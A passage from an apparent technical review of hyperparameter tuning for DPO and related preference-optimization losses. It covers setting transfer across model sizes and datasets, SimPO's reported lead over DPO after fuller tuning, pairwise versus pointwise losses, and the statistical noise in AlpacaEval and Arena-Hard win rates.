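| 1.7B | $4 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.02 | $8 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 4B | $4 \times 10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
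| 8B | $4 \times 10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 14B | $4 \times 10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.02 |

For the three larger models, the best learning rate on static benchmarks was five to ten times the best rate on chat benchmarks. Several of the best values, including every β of 0.01, lie at the edge of the grid, so better settings may lie outside it.

The chat benchmarks ranked the settings in largely similar orders, with average pairwise rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84, depending on model size. For the static benchmarks, the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27. The static benchmarks test different abilities, so some disagreement is natural, but it means no single setting was best for all of them. The two judges ranked the settings almost identically for models of 1.7B and larger, with correlations of 0.90 or more. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, so the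 chat results for the smallest model depend heavily on the judge.

### Settings do not carry over reliably

Many teams take DPO's settings from an earlier paper. To test how reliable this is, Mahadik and colleagues compared how the nine shared settings ranked at different model sizes. On chat benchmarks, the rankings were similar between 0.6B and 1.7B (a correlation of 0.70) and among 4B, 8B and 14B (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that ranked high for the small models tended to rank low for the large ones.

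The difference in model size was also a poor guide to how well a setting would transfer. Over all eleven benchmarks, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with β at 0.01 was the best shared setting at both 0.6B and 1.7B. At 4B it was almost the worst, with a regret of 0.997, yet at 8B its regret was only 0.287. The 8B model's best setting worked well at 4B, with a regret of 0.028, while the 4B model's best setting had a regret of 0.784 at 14B.

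Rankings from different model families agreed for the smallest pair of models (0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 1B) and conflicted for the two larger pairs (−0.67 and −0.40). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes the same problem. OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than an existing recipe for Llama 3.1 used, and the best rate in a DPO sweep from $8 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ was $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

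Changing the preference data had an even larger effect. Judged by all eleven benchmarks, the best of the nine shared settings on Dolci had β = 0.01 at every model size, but its learning rate fell from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for the two smallest models to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at 4B and $10^{-6}$ for the two largest. On UltraFeedback, the best learning rate was $4 \times 10^{-6}$ at every size, and the best β was 0.01 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the others. The next table gives the regret from using each dataset's best setting on the other dataset.

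| Setting taken from | Used on | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | UltraFeedback | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UltraFeedback | Dolci | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. Regret does not measure the gap between the best and worst scores, so a regret of 1.00 can mean either a small or a large drop in score.

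Mahadik and colleagues conclude that the best settings depend on the preference data. The length of the runs may explain part of this result. Every run lasted one epoch, which meant 469 updates on UltraFeedback and about 2,030 on the larger Dolci. With linear decay, the learning rates over a run sum to about 0.0009 for a peak of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and 469 updates, and about 0.0010 for a peak of $10^{-6}$ and 2,030 updates. Both datasets may therefore require a similar amount of training. We can't tell from this grid, because β changed as well and the winning values lie at the edges. Either way, a DPO baseline may be poor if its settings come from a paper that used another dataset.

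### Over-optimization

A high learning rate can take the model past the point where more training helps, and the decline that follows is called over-optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) documented it for DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

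As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates first rose and then fell. A curve from earlier work on reward models fitted this pattern well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The win rate peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the derivative is zero, and falls as the model moves further from the reference model.

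In the 6.9B runs with small β, which let the model move furthest, win rates peaked about a quarter of the way through the first epoch, then fell. The 1B model drifted even further and got worse almost immediately. IPO was less affected at the same β, as expected from its fixed target margin. Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither training loss nor accuracy in telling chosen answers from rejected ones predicted the win rate well, which agrees with the later results on validation loss.

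*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a sweep over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. Each run lasted one epoch, so the number of pairs determined the number of updates. Performance rose up to a point that differed between tasks, then fell with further training. The developers therefore tuned the size of the dataset rather than assuming that more pairs would help.

They settled on very different values for different models. The 7B Instruct model, which answers directly, trained on 260,000 pairs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The 7B Think model, which writes out long reasoning first, trained on 150,000 pairs at $8 \times 10^{-8}$, and the 32B Think model trained on 200,000 pairs at $7 \times 10^{-8}$. All three used the same version of DPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, with β = 5. The learning rates of the two 7B models differ by a factor of 12.5, even though the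 models have the same loss, β, batch size and number of parameters.

### Where the settings mattered less

In some experiments, learning rate and β hardly changed the results. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. With β at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, accuracy stayed between 89.69% and 89.75%, and changing the learning rate moved it by less than 0.2 points.

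The task explains much of this stability. With only two possible answers, DPO works almost like supervised training, and the model cannot drift into long or strange text as it can in open conversation. DPO also added little, reaching 90.05% at best against 89.87% for SFT alone. The effect of the learning rate was small in absolute terms but close in size to DPO's gain over SFT. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and treat differences this small as descriptive.

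A chat experiment with a narrow range of settings was also inconclusive. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed two losses that add a margin for how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer, along with a learned scale for each prompt. They trained a 1B Llama model with each loss at three learning rates, for one epoch (52 updates) or two (104 updates). A reward model then compared its answers to 224 prompts with those of a single DPO model. The win rates were:

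| Loss and updates | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage-only, 52 | 54.7% | 56.9% | 55.4% |
| Advantage-only, 104 | 56.0% | 55.8% | 54.7% |
| Whole-residual, 52 | 56.0% | 57.8% | 50.0% |
| Whole-residual, 104 | 60.3% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

The twelve win rates span ten points, with no pattern. For the whole-residual loss, a second epoch added four points at the lowest learning rate, removed nearly five at the middle one and added seven at the highest. Each setting had one seed. Sampling 224 prompts gives each win rate a standard error of about 3.3 points (a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.5), which is larger than the 2.5-point standard deviation of the twelve results. The settings may have had a real effect, but an experiment of this size could not detect it reliably.

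The table still shows how much a comparison can depend on which cell a paper reports. The 60.3% is also the whole-residual loss's figure in Khorasani and colleagues' main comparison on this dataset. That loss averages 55.7% over its six settings, and the other loss averages 55.6%.

### What a default setting can cost

The 295-point gap at 4B overstates the error in a typical DPO baseline. It compares the best and worst of 16 settings, and a careful team would notice if its DPO model scored below the SFT model. The gap also depends on how wide a grid the researchers chose. Adding a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ would probably have widened the gap by producing an even worse model, without making anyone's actual baseline worse. Mahadik and colleagues also ran each setting with only one seed, and their Elo evaluation samples both the answers and the judge's verdicts at random. The top setting was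 therefore probably a little lucky and the bottom one a little unlucky, which widened the gap further.

A default setting is more likely to fall somewhere in between. Taking the measured range at face value, this is what it would cost at 4B:

| Position below the best setting | Elo points lost | Best setting's win probability against it | Share of DPO's gain over SFT lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the range | 30 | 54% | 17% |
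| 25% | 74 | 60% | 42% |
| 50% | 148 | 70% | 84% |
| 100% | 295 | 85% | 168% |

Even the smaller drops in performance are large compared with the gains that papers report. Suppose a well-tuned DPO model would win 25% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and its odds of winning change in line with its Elo rating. At a setting a quarter of the way down the range, it would win only about 18%. That seven-point drop is larger than the biggest lead Meng and colleagues found for SimPO over DPO, which was 6.4 points. They searched DPO's settings, so a poor setting does not explain their result. But a team that ran DPO once, at a setting borrowed from other work, could report a lead of that size for a new loss function that is no better than DPO.

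It is harder to say how often this happens. In the experiments on model size, borrowed settings ranged from almost the best to almost the worst, and neither the similarity of the models nor a low validation loss predicted how well a setting would do. Short trial runs can reduce the compute needed to find a good setting, but they have to use the same model and data as the comparison.

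## What happens when every method is tuned?

A team can avoid the weak baselines described above by tuning every method it compares, including DPO. Meng and colleagues did this in 2024 and still found SimPO ahead of DPO in all four of their setups, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues later searched a wider range of β values, most of SimPO's lead disappeared.

### SimPO's lead and the search behind it

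Meng and colleagues worked with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In their two Base setups, they ran SFT themselves on UltraChat, a dataset of AI-written conversations, and then trained on UltraFeedback. In their two Instruct setups, they started from models that the developers had already trained to follow instructions. The 6.4-point lead comes from Mistral Base:

| Mistral Base | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
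|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 9.4% | 7.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |

In the other three setups, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 5.3 points above DPO's. Of the seven other methods compared, only R-DPO, which adds a length correction to DPO, ever beat DPO on this measure, by at most 2.3 points. KTO and ORPO lost to DPO in every setup, although the papers that introduced them reported gains over it.

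In preliminary runs with three batch sizes and up to three epochs, Meng and colleagues found that batches of 128 and a single epoch generally worked best for all methods. They then gave each method four learning rates ($3$, $5$ and $6 \times 10^{-7}$, and $10^{-6}$) and searched these coefficients:

| Method | Values searched | Settings, with four learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
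| IPO | β: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 16 |
| SimPO | β: 2.0, 2.5; γ: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 |

The range of β values tested for IPO was poor. The four values set target margins of 50, 5, 1 and 0.5. They correspond to DPO β values of about 0.04, 0.4, 2 and 4 if we match the methods by the margin at which the gradient weight halves. Only the first is within the range tested for DPO. The other three keep the model very close to the SFT model, so IPO probably had four useful settings instead of 16.

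The search range for DPO's β may also have ended too early. Meng and colleagues noticed that a smaller β could raise the win rate on Mistral Base, but the smallest value they tried was 0.01. SimPO's best settings were at the edges of its search range, with γ at 1.6 on Mistral Base and 0.3 on Mistral Instruct. Both values are outside the 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend.

Without length normalization, SimPO fell to 11.9% on Mistral Base, below DPO. With the target margin γ set to zero, it reached 16.8%, only 1.7 points above DPO, so the margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead. On Mistral Instruct, the margin accounts for 1.2 points of a 5.3-point lead. γ is part of the objective, but tuning it also multiplies the number of settings by six, so some of its contribution could come from the larger search.

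### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO with four less common losses: APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning). These four are pointwise, meaning they treat the two answers separately. The first three use DPO's log-ratio, and ASFT uses ORPO's odds.

For every method, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a base model with one epoch of SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then one epoch of preference optimization on UltraFeedback with batches of 128. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, generally with four learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

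The tuning budgets were not quite equal. On the Llama models, DPO and IPO were run at three learning rates, because scores were already falling as the rate decreased. On Llama 8B, SimPO was run at only one, $6 \times 10^{-7}$, with γ fixed at half of β. Meng and colleagues had found this learning rate and ratio best for Llama 3 Base, so SimPO's seven runs on Llama 8B also drew on an earlier search.

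### What ORPO and ASFT had been missing

ORPO and ASFT originally had a single training stage and no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether this design held them back, using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback for both kinds of training. For the single-stage versions, they searched three learning rates, four values of λ, and one or two epochs. The two-stage versions had one epoch of SFT and one of preference optimization, so total training was similar.

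| Llama 3.1 8B | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ORPO, single stage | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| ORPO after SFT, SFT term kept | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| ORPO after SFT, SFT term removed | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| ASFT, single stage | 14.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| ASFT after SFT, SFT term kept | 11.4% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| ASFT after SFT, SFT term removed | 16.4% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
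| DPO after SFT | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

A separate SFT stage did not help on its own. Also removing the SFT term from the second stage raised ORPO from 13.4% to 24.1%. Both runs started from the same SFT model, so the comparison isolates the change in the loss fairly well. The 9.3-point gain over single-stage ORPO is harder to interpret, because the single-stage runs used learning rates at least six times as high.

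The algebra suggests why the SFT term was unnecessary. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the per-token probabilities of the two answers, ASFT's preference term simplifies to

$$-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$$

The first part is already an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Adding a second SFT loss gives more weight to imitating that answer and less to pushing the rejected answer down.

The original ORPO and ASFT losses correspond to β = 1. With the learning rate fixed at its best value for that setting, tuning β added 3.5 points to ORPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama 8B and 8.3 points to ASFT's. On a summarization task with Llama 3B, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT, whose best β was 0.001. Poor tuning can therefore make new methods, as well as baselines, look worse than they are.

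### The ranking after tuning

With β and the learning rate tuned for every loss, and SFT on UltraChat, these were the best results:

| Loss | 3B, length-controlled | 3B, Arena-Hard | 8B, length-controlled | 8B, raw | 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.02% | 1.4% | 10.27% | 5.44% | 2.6% |
| DPO | 11.43% | 6.8% | 26.82% | 23.69% | 19.0% |
| IPO | 11.24% | 6.8% | 28.18% | 24.43% | 19.1% |
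| SimPO | 10.56% | 6.4% | 27.65% | 25.62% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 10.67% | 6.6% | 28.25% | 28.59% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | 10.36% | 6.0% | 23.15% | 19.03% | 17.3% |
| NCA | 10.33% | 5.1% | 23.21% | 18.67% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | 10.62% | 4.8% | 23.19% | 18.85% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | 10.63% | 5.1% | 20.82% | 16.34% | 13.5% |

At 3B, all eight length-controlled win rates lie within 1.1 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about half a point. DPO has the highest win rate, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the losses.

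At 8B, the four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are within 1.5 points of each other on the length-controlled measure. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors in the two scores are independent. In raw win rate it leads by 4.9 points, more than two and a half standard errors. Most of that lead disappears after the length correction, so longer answers are a likely explanation. The conclusion that no loss clearly beats DPO therefore depends on preferring the length-controlled measure.

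The methods differed even less on the summarization task. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each model with reference summaries. Models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the comparisons, and the ASFT model won 87.2%. Win rates this high leave little room for one objective to do better than another.

Answers to maths problems can be checked without a judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on preference pairs of worked solutions, then checked their final answers on six benchmarks. DPO had the highest average at both sizes, with 30.2% and 32.8%, compared with 28.9% and 31.5% for SimPO. SimPO's best β was 20 at both sizes, which was the largest value tried and about ten times what Meng and colleagues recommend for chat.

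### Pairwise against pointwise losses

The largest difference in the table above is between the pairwise and pointwise losses at 8B. On average, the pairwise losses score 5.1 points higher on the length-controlled measure, and the weakest of them beats the strongest pointwise loss by 3.6 points.

To test whether chance could produce this pattern, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. The division into pairwise and pointwise losses gave the largest difference, which would happen by chance one time in 70 (p = 0.014). This is the smallest p-value possible in this test with eight losses. At 3B, the difference was half a point (p = 0.057).

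This test assumes that nobody chose the grouping after seeing which losses did well. Results from other models make that less of a worry. Every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on Mistral 7B, and the same was true for these eight losses on maths at 14B. At 7B, though, the two groups did about equally well on maths.

The limited range of learning rates leaves some doubt about the size of the gap. On Llama 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tested and might have improved at a lower one, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate and might have improved at a higher one. On Mistral, all four pairwise losses did best at the lowest rate and still won, so the choice of range probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

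The proposed explanation starts from what each loss ignores. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, $s_w - s_l$, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. ASFT's preference loss is $-\log \sigma(s_w) - \log \sigma(-s_l)$. If both scores rise together, it changes at the rate

$$\sigma(s_w) - 1 + \sigma(s_l)$$

This is zero only when the two sigmoids sum to 1. Pointwise training therefore also adjusts the overall level of the scores for each prompt, although that level doesn't affect which answer is better. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this adjustment uses up some of the model's capacity.

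They tested the idea on small artificial networks, with a tuned learning rate for each loss and 1,000 seeds per configuration. When all prompts had the same average quality, the two kinds of loss ranked answers equally well. When half of the prompts had higher scores for both answers, the pairwise losses did better in medium-sized networks. The gap closed in larger networks, which had enough capacity to learn both the average quality for each prompt and the ranking of its answers. This fits the language model results, where the gap was small at 3B, large at 8B and small again on the easy summarization task.

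A better schedule probably doesn't explain the gap at 8B, where the pairwise losses generally reached higher win rates than the pointwise losses at the same KL divergence from the reference model. If the pointwise losses had only trained too fast or too slowly, they should have matched those win rates at the same divergence.

ORPO and ASFT are closely matched after the changes to both, because they then use the same odds and the same kind of β. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher at 8B. On maths, Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried two other ways of scoring an answer, each in a pairwise and a pointwise version. The pairwise version scored higher each time, by 0.2 to 0.3 points at 7B and 0.9 to 2.4 at 14B.

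They conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters more than how an answer is scored. That holds for the established losses, but one of the two additional scores did badly in both its pairwise and pointwise versions. It comes from a DPO variant based on the forward KL divergence, which measures divergence in the opposite direction from DPO's. Its pairwise version averaged 28.4% at 14B, against 32.8% for DPO and about 31% for each of the four standard pointwise losses. It was tried at only one learning rate at that size, but it also came behind all eight losses at 7B. A new objective can therefore make a model substantially worse, even if nobody has yet found one that substantially improves on DPO.

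### Why SimPO's lead shrank

The two studies are easiest to compare on the 8B Llama models, where both used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preferences. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Study | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 3.8 points |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 10.3% | 26.8% | 27.7% | 0.8 points |

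The later study started from a better SFT model, so the gains over SFT are more informative than the final scores. SimPO's gain rose from 15.8 to 17.4 points, while DPO's rose from 12.0 to 16.6. SimPO's lead therefore shrank from 3.8 to 0.8 points, as one would expect if a weak DPO baseline had produced much of the original lead. DPO's best β in the later study was 0.003, less than a third of the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried.

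IPO changed even more. On Mistral, it rose from 11.8% in the earlier study to 24.5% in the later one, above SimPO's original 21.5%. Its best β was 0.001, which corresponds to a target margin of 500, ten times the largest target in the earlier search. All four pairwise losses scored between 22.5% and 24.5%.

β was not the only difference between the Mistral experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a lower learning rate for SFT ($6 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-5}$), a shorter warm-up, linear instead of cosine decay, and a sampling temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.7 when generating answers. Any of these could have raised IPO's score. But each study applied them to all of its methods, so they do not easily explain how IPO went from 9.7 points behind SimPO to slightly ahead.

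The optimizer may also have brought the losses closer together. Gorbatovski and colleagues clipped gradients at a norm of 2 and set Adam's running average of squared gradients to cover about 20 steps. Both choices weaken the built-in decay that distinguishes DPO's schedule from SimPO's. The tuned losses might have stayed further apart if the average had covered the standard 1,000 steps.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) also found a small lead for SimPO on Mistral Base. In its Zephyr setting, the length-controlled win rates were 15.7% for DPO and 16.1% for SimPO. DPO scored about the same as in the original study by Meng and colleagues, who followed Zephyr's training pipeline, but SimPO scored 5.4 points lower. Less successful tuning of SimPO could produce that pattern, so this result is weaker evidence against the original lead than the results on Llama 8B. On a different preference dataset,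 HelpSteer2, SimPO led by 2.7 points on Mistral Base and 1.8 on Mistral Instruct.

Researchers may copy published baseline scores instead of training the baselines again. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), which proposes a new alignment method, took its offline baseline scores from Meng and colleagues, while its own runs used a generation temperature chosen from five candidates. Copying saves a great deal of compute, but the narrow range searched for IPO in 2024 can then still affect later comparisons.

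### Similar best results, different typical results

DPO and SimPO can also have similar best results but differ in how hard those results are to find. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, then tested it on prompts from a different dataset with similar aims. A reward model scored the answers.

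Besides DPO and SimPO, they included LN-DPO, which divides DPO's log-ratio for each answer by the answer's length. Because LN-DPO keeps DPO's reference model but normalizes for length as SimPO does, it helps show which part of SimPO matters. For each method, they searched learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, with one or three epochs. They combined these with five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. The project took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, more than five times the eight-loss study's compute time.

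At their best settings, the three methods came out close:

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen answer | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Average length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

In a direct comparison, SimPO's answer beat DPO's on 51.12% of prompts and lost on 47.51%, with ties on the rest. Leaving out the ties, this is an Elo difference of

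$$400 \log_{10} \frac{51.12}{47.51} \approx 13$$

Changing DPO's settings at 4B moved its rating by up to 295 points in the experiments described earlier. LN-DPO led DPO by under two points, so length normalization barely improved the win rate at the best settings. Its benefit was that answers of similar quality were 16% shorter and the model stayed closer to the SFT model. SimPO shortened answers by 23%.

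Ahrabian and colleagues then compared models at the 75th percentile of each method's results, where the settings are good but not the best. DPO's answer now beat SimPO's on only 44.33% of prompts. If ties were about as common as before, SimPO led by around 35 Elo points. Across the whole grid, SimPO and LN-DPO also had better average results than DPO, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model.

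### Is easier tuning progress?

Ahrabian and colleagues criticize the common practice of comparing a new method's best result with a baseline at default settings. They also argue that typical results matter more than best results to most users, who cannot run a broad search over settings. By that standard, a method that does well at most settings is an improvement even if its best result is no higher than the baseline's.

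How a method performs at "most settings" depends on which settings the researchers include. DPO's β ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, and SimPO's from 1.0 to 2.5. For a 120-token answer, DPO's average length in this experiment, SimPO's range is equivalent to a DPO β of 0.008 to 0.021. Only one of DPO's five values falls in that range. The other four are larger and make the gradient fade sooner, which may be why so many DPO runs barely changed the model. A DPO grid from 0.005 to 0.02 might have produced a much better 75th percentile.

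SimPO's narrow range also reflects knowledge from earlier searches. Meng and colleagues had already published good values of β and γ, and Ahrabian and colleagues built their grid around those values. The published values help anyone using SimPO on similar data, but a similar search could find good values for DPO too. They also don't suit every task, since SimPO did best on maths with a β far outside the recommended range.

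Gorbatovski and colleagues measured ease of tuning differently, by averaging each loss's three best settings. These are the length-controlled win rates for the pairwise losses:

| Loss | 3B, best | 3B, average of top three | 8B, best | 8B, average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.43% | 11.17% | 26.82% | 26.16% |
| IPO | 11.24% | 11.16% | 28.18% | 27.07% |
| SimPO | 10.56% | 10.17% | 27.65% | 26.99% |
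| ORPO | 10.67% | 10.04% | 28.25% | 25.67% |

ORPO had the highest single score at 8B, but its second- and third-best settings averaged only 24.4%, so it ranks last on the top-three measure. SimPO's average at 8B was 0.8 points above DPO's even though it had only seven settings and DPO had 18, but SimPO benefited from a learning rate taken from earlier work. At 3B, DPO was a point ahead. These results do not show that SimPO is consistently easier to tune than DPO.

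Because SimPO needs no reference model, it runs faster and uses less memory than a standard DPO implementation, whatever grid is used. Meng and colleagues measured a run time about 20% shorter and peak memory use about 10% lower, though they note that DPO can match the memory use if the implementation handles the reference model's calculations separately. With the shorter run time, a team could run about five SimPO settings in the time that four DPO settings take.

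The benefit of using a method that is easier to tune depends on how many settings a team tries. Call a setting good if it comes within a point of the method's best result. If a share $q$ of settings is good, the chance of finding at least one in $k$ random tries is $1 - (1-q)^k$. When half of the settings are good, two tries find one 75% of the time. When only a tenth are good, two tries find one 19% of the time, 12 tries 72%, and 22 tries 90%. The easier method is therefore a much better choice for a team with two runs, but only slightly better for a team with 22.

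## How much of a reported gain could be chance?

Two training runs with the same method and settings would still produce different win rates, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. A different set of test prompts would also change the scores. Searching for the best settings inflates the reported result, because the run with the highest score usually got there partly by luck. Each of these effects can change a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by a percentage point or more.

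### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose that the judge marks each of $N$ prompts as a win or a loss, and that the model would win a share $p$ of all the prompts that the benchmark could have contained. A single verdict has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the average of $N$ independent verdicts has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 805 prompts and a win rate of 25%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 22% to 28%.

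AlpacaEval 2's judge outputs probabilities, which could make the variance smaller, but the formula works well in practice. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) lists standard errors from the official AlpacaEval software. For a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with a raw win rate of 16.8%, the standard error was 1.32 points, the same as the formula gives. Length-controlled win rates can have smaller standard errors, about 0.7 points for the 8B models of Gorbatovski and colleagues, probably because the regression removes some of the variation between prompts.

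Arena-Hard's two judgments per prompt compare the same pair of answers, so they carry less information than judgments on two separate prompts. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which accounting for such repetition more than tripled the standard errors. With two judgments per prompt, it can increase them by a factor of at most 1.4.

### Why paired comparisons are tighter

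If two models with win rates near 25% each answered their own random set of 805 prompts, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.5$, or about 2.2 points. Only a gap above 4.2 points would be significant at the 5% level, meaning that equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

In fact both models answer the same prompts, and they tend to win and lose on the same ones. The variance of the difference is therefore smaller:

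$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

For example, suppose that out of 805 prompts, DPO wins on 201 and a new method wins on 225, a gain of 3.0 points. If both win on the same 138 prompts, the new method wins 87 that DPO loses, and DPO wins 63 that the new method loses. Only these 150 prompts distinguish the methods. The standard error of the gain is about $\sqrt{150}/805$, or 1.5 points, so the gain is right at the usual threshold for significance. With an unpaired test on the same scores, a gain of this size could easily be chance.

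*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the standard error of the paired difference in score for many pairs of models on tests such as coding problems. On most tests, it was about the same as the standard error of a single model's score, as in this example, though it can be smaller for similar models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing differences question by question. This requires the individual verdicts for both models, which a published win rate does not provide.

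Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. The noise in the answers was usually larger in paired comparisons, and researchers can reduce it by averaging scores over several answers per question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models at around 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

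### A gain of half a point

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to DPO's loss that depends on the reference model's probabilities. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's raw win rate was 25.15% and DPO's was 24.60%. The 0.55-point difference is between four and five prompts out of 805. With a paired standard error of 1.5 points, a method exactly as good as DPO would have more than a one-in-three chance of leading it by at least that much.

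CPO also led by 1.5 points in length-controlled win rate and by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard, where its 90% confidence interval (30.7% to 35.0%) does not overlap with DPO's (27.2% to 30.4%). The Arena-Hard result is much better evidence of a difference between these two trained models, but it does not show whether two new training runs would differ in the same way.

### What changes when only the seed changes

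Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, repeated their runs with new seeds. Their method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), resembles SimPO but gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model's parameters change slightly in an unfavourable direction. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct with each method on three seeds and kept all other settings fixed. These are the length-controlled win rates:

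| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.44% | 30.88% | 33.01% | 31.44% | 1.37 |
| GAPO | 33.89% | 34.34% | 35.30% | 34.51% | 0.72 |
| Gain | 3.45 | 3.46 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 0.67 |

SimPO's best seed was 2.6 points above its worst. In raw win rate, SimPO averaged 33.83% with a standard deviation of 1.40 points, and GAPO averaged 38.19% with a standard deviation of 0.48 points. The gain of 4.36 points is about three times SimPO's standard deviation and five times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. Chance in training is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but with three runs per method, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 7.5 points.

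Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for SimPO's standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 8.8 points. The calculations below use 1.4 points as a plausible value, but it may differ for other models and datasets.

Some of this variation may not reflect differences in quality. Two equally good models write different answers to the same prompts, and the judge will score one set higher by chance. If half of the variance in verdicts came from this source, it alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 points at SimPO's win rate. Averaging verdicts over several answers per prompt would show how much variation between training runs remains.

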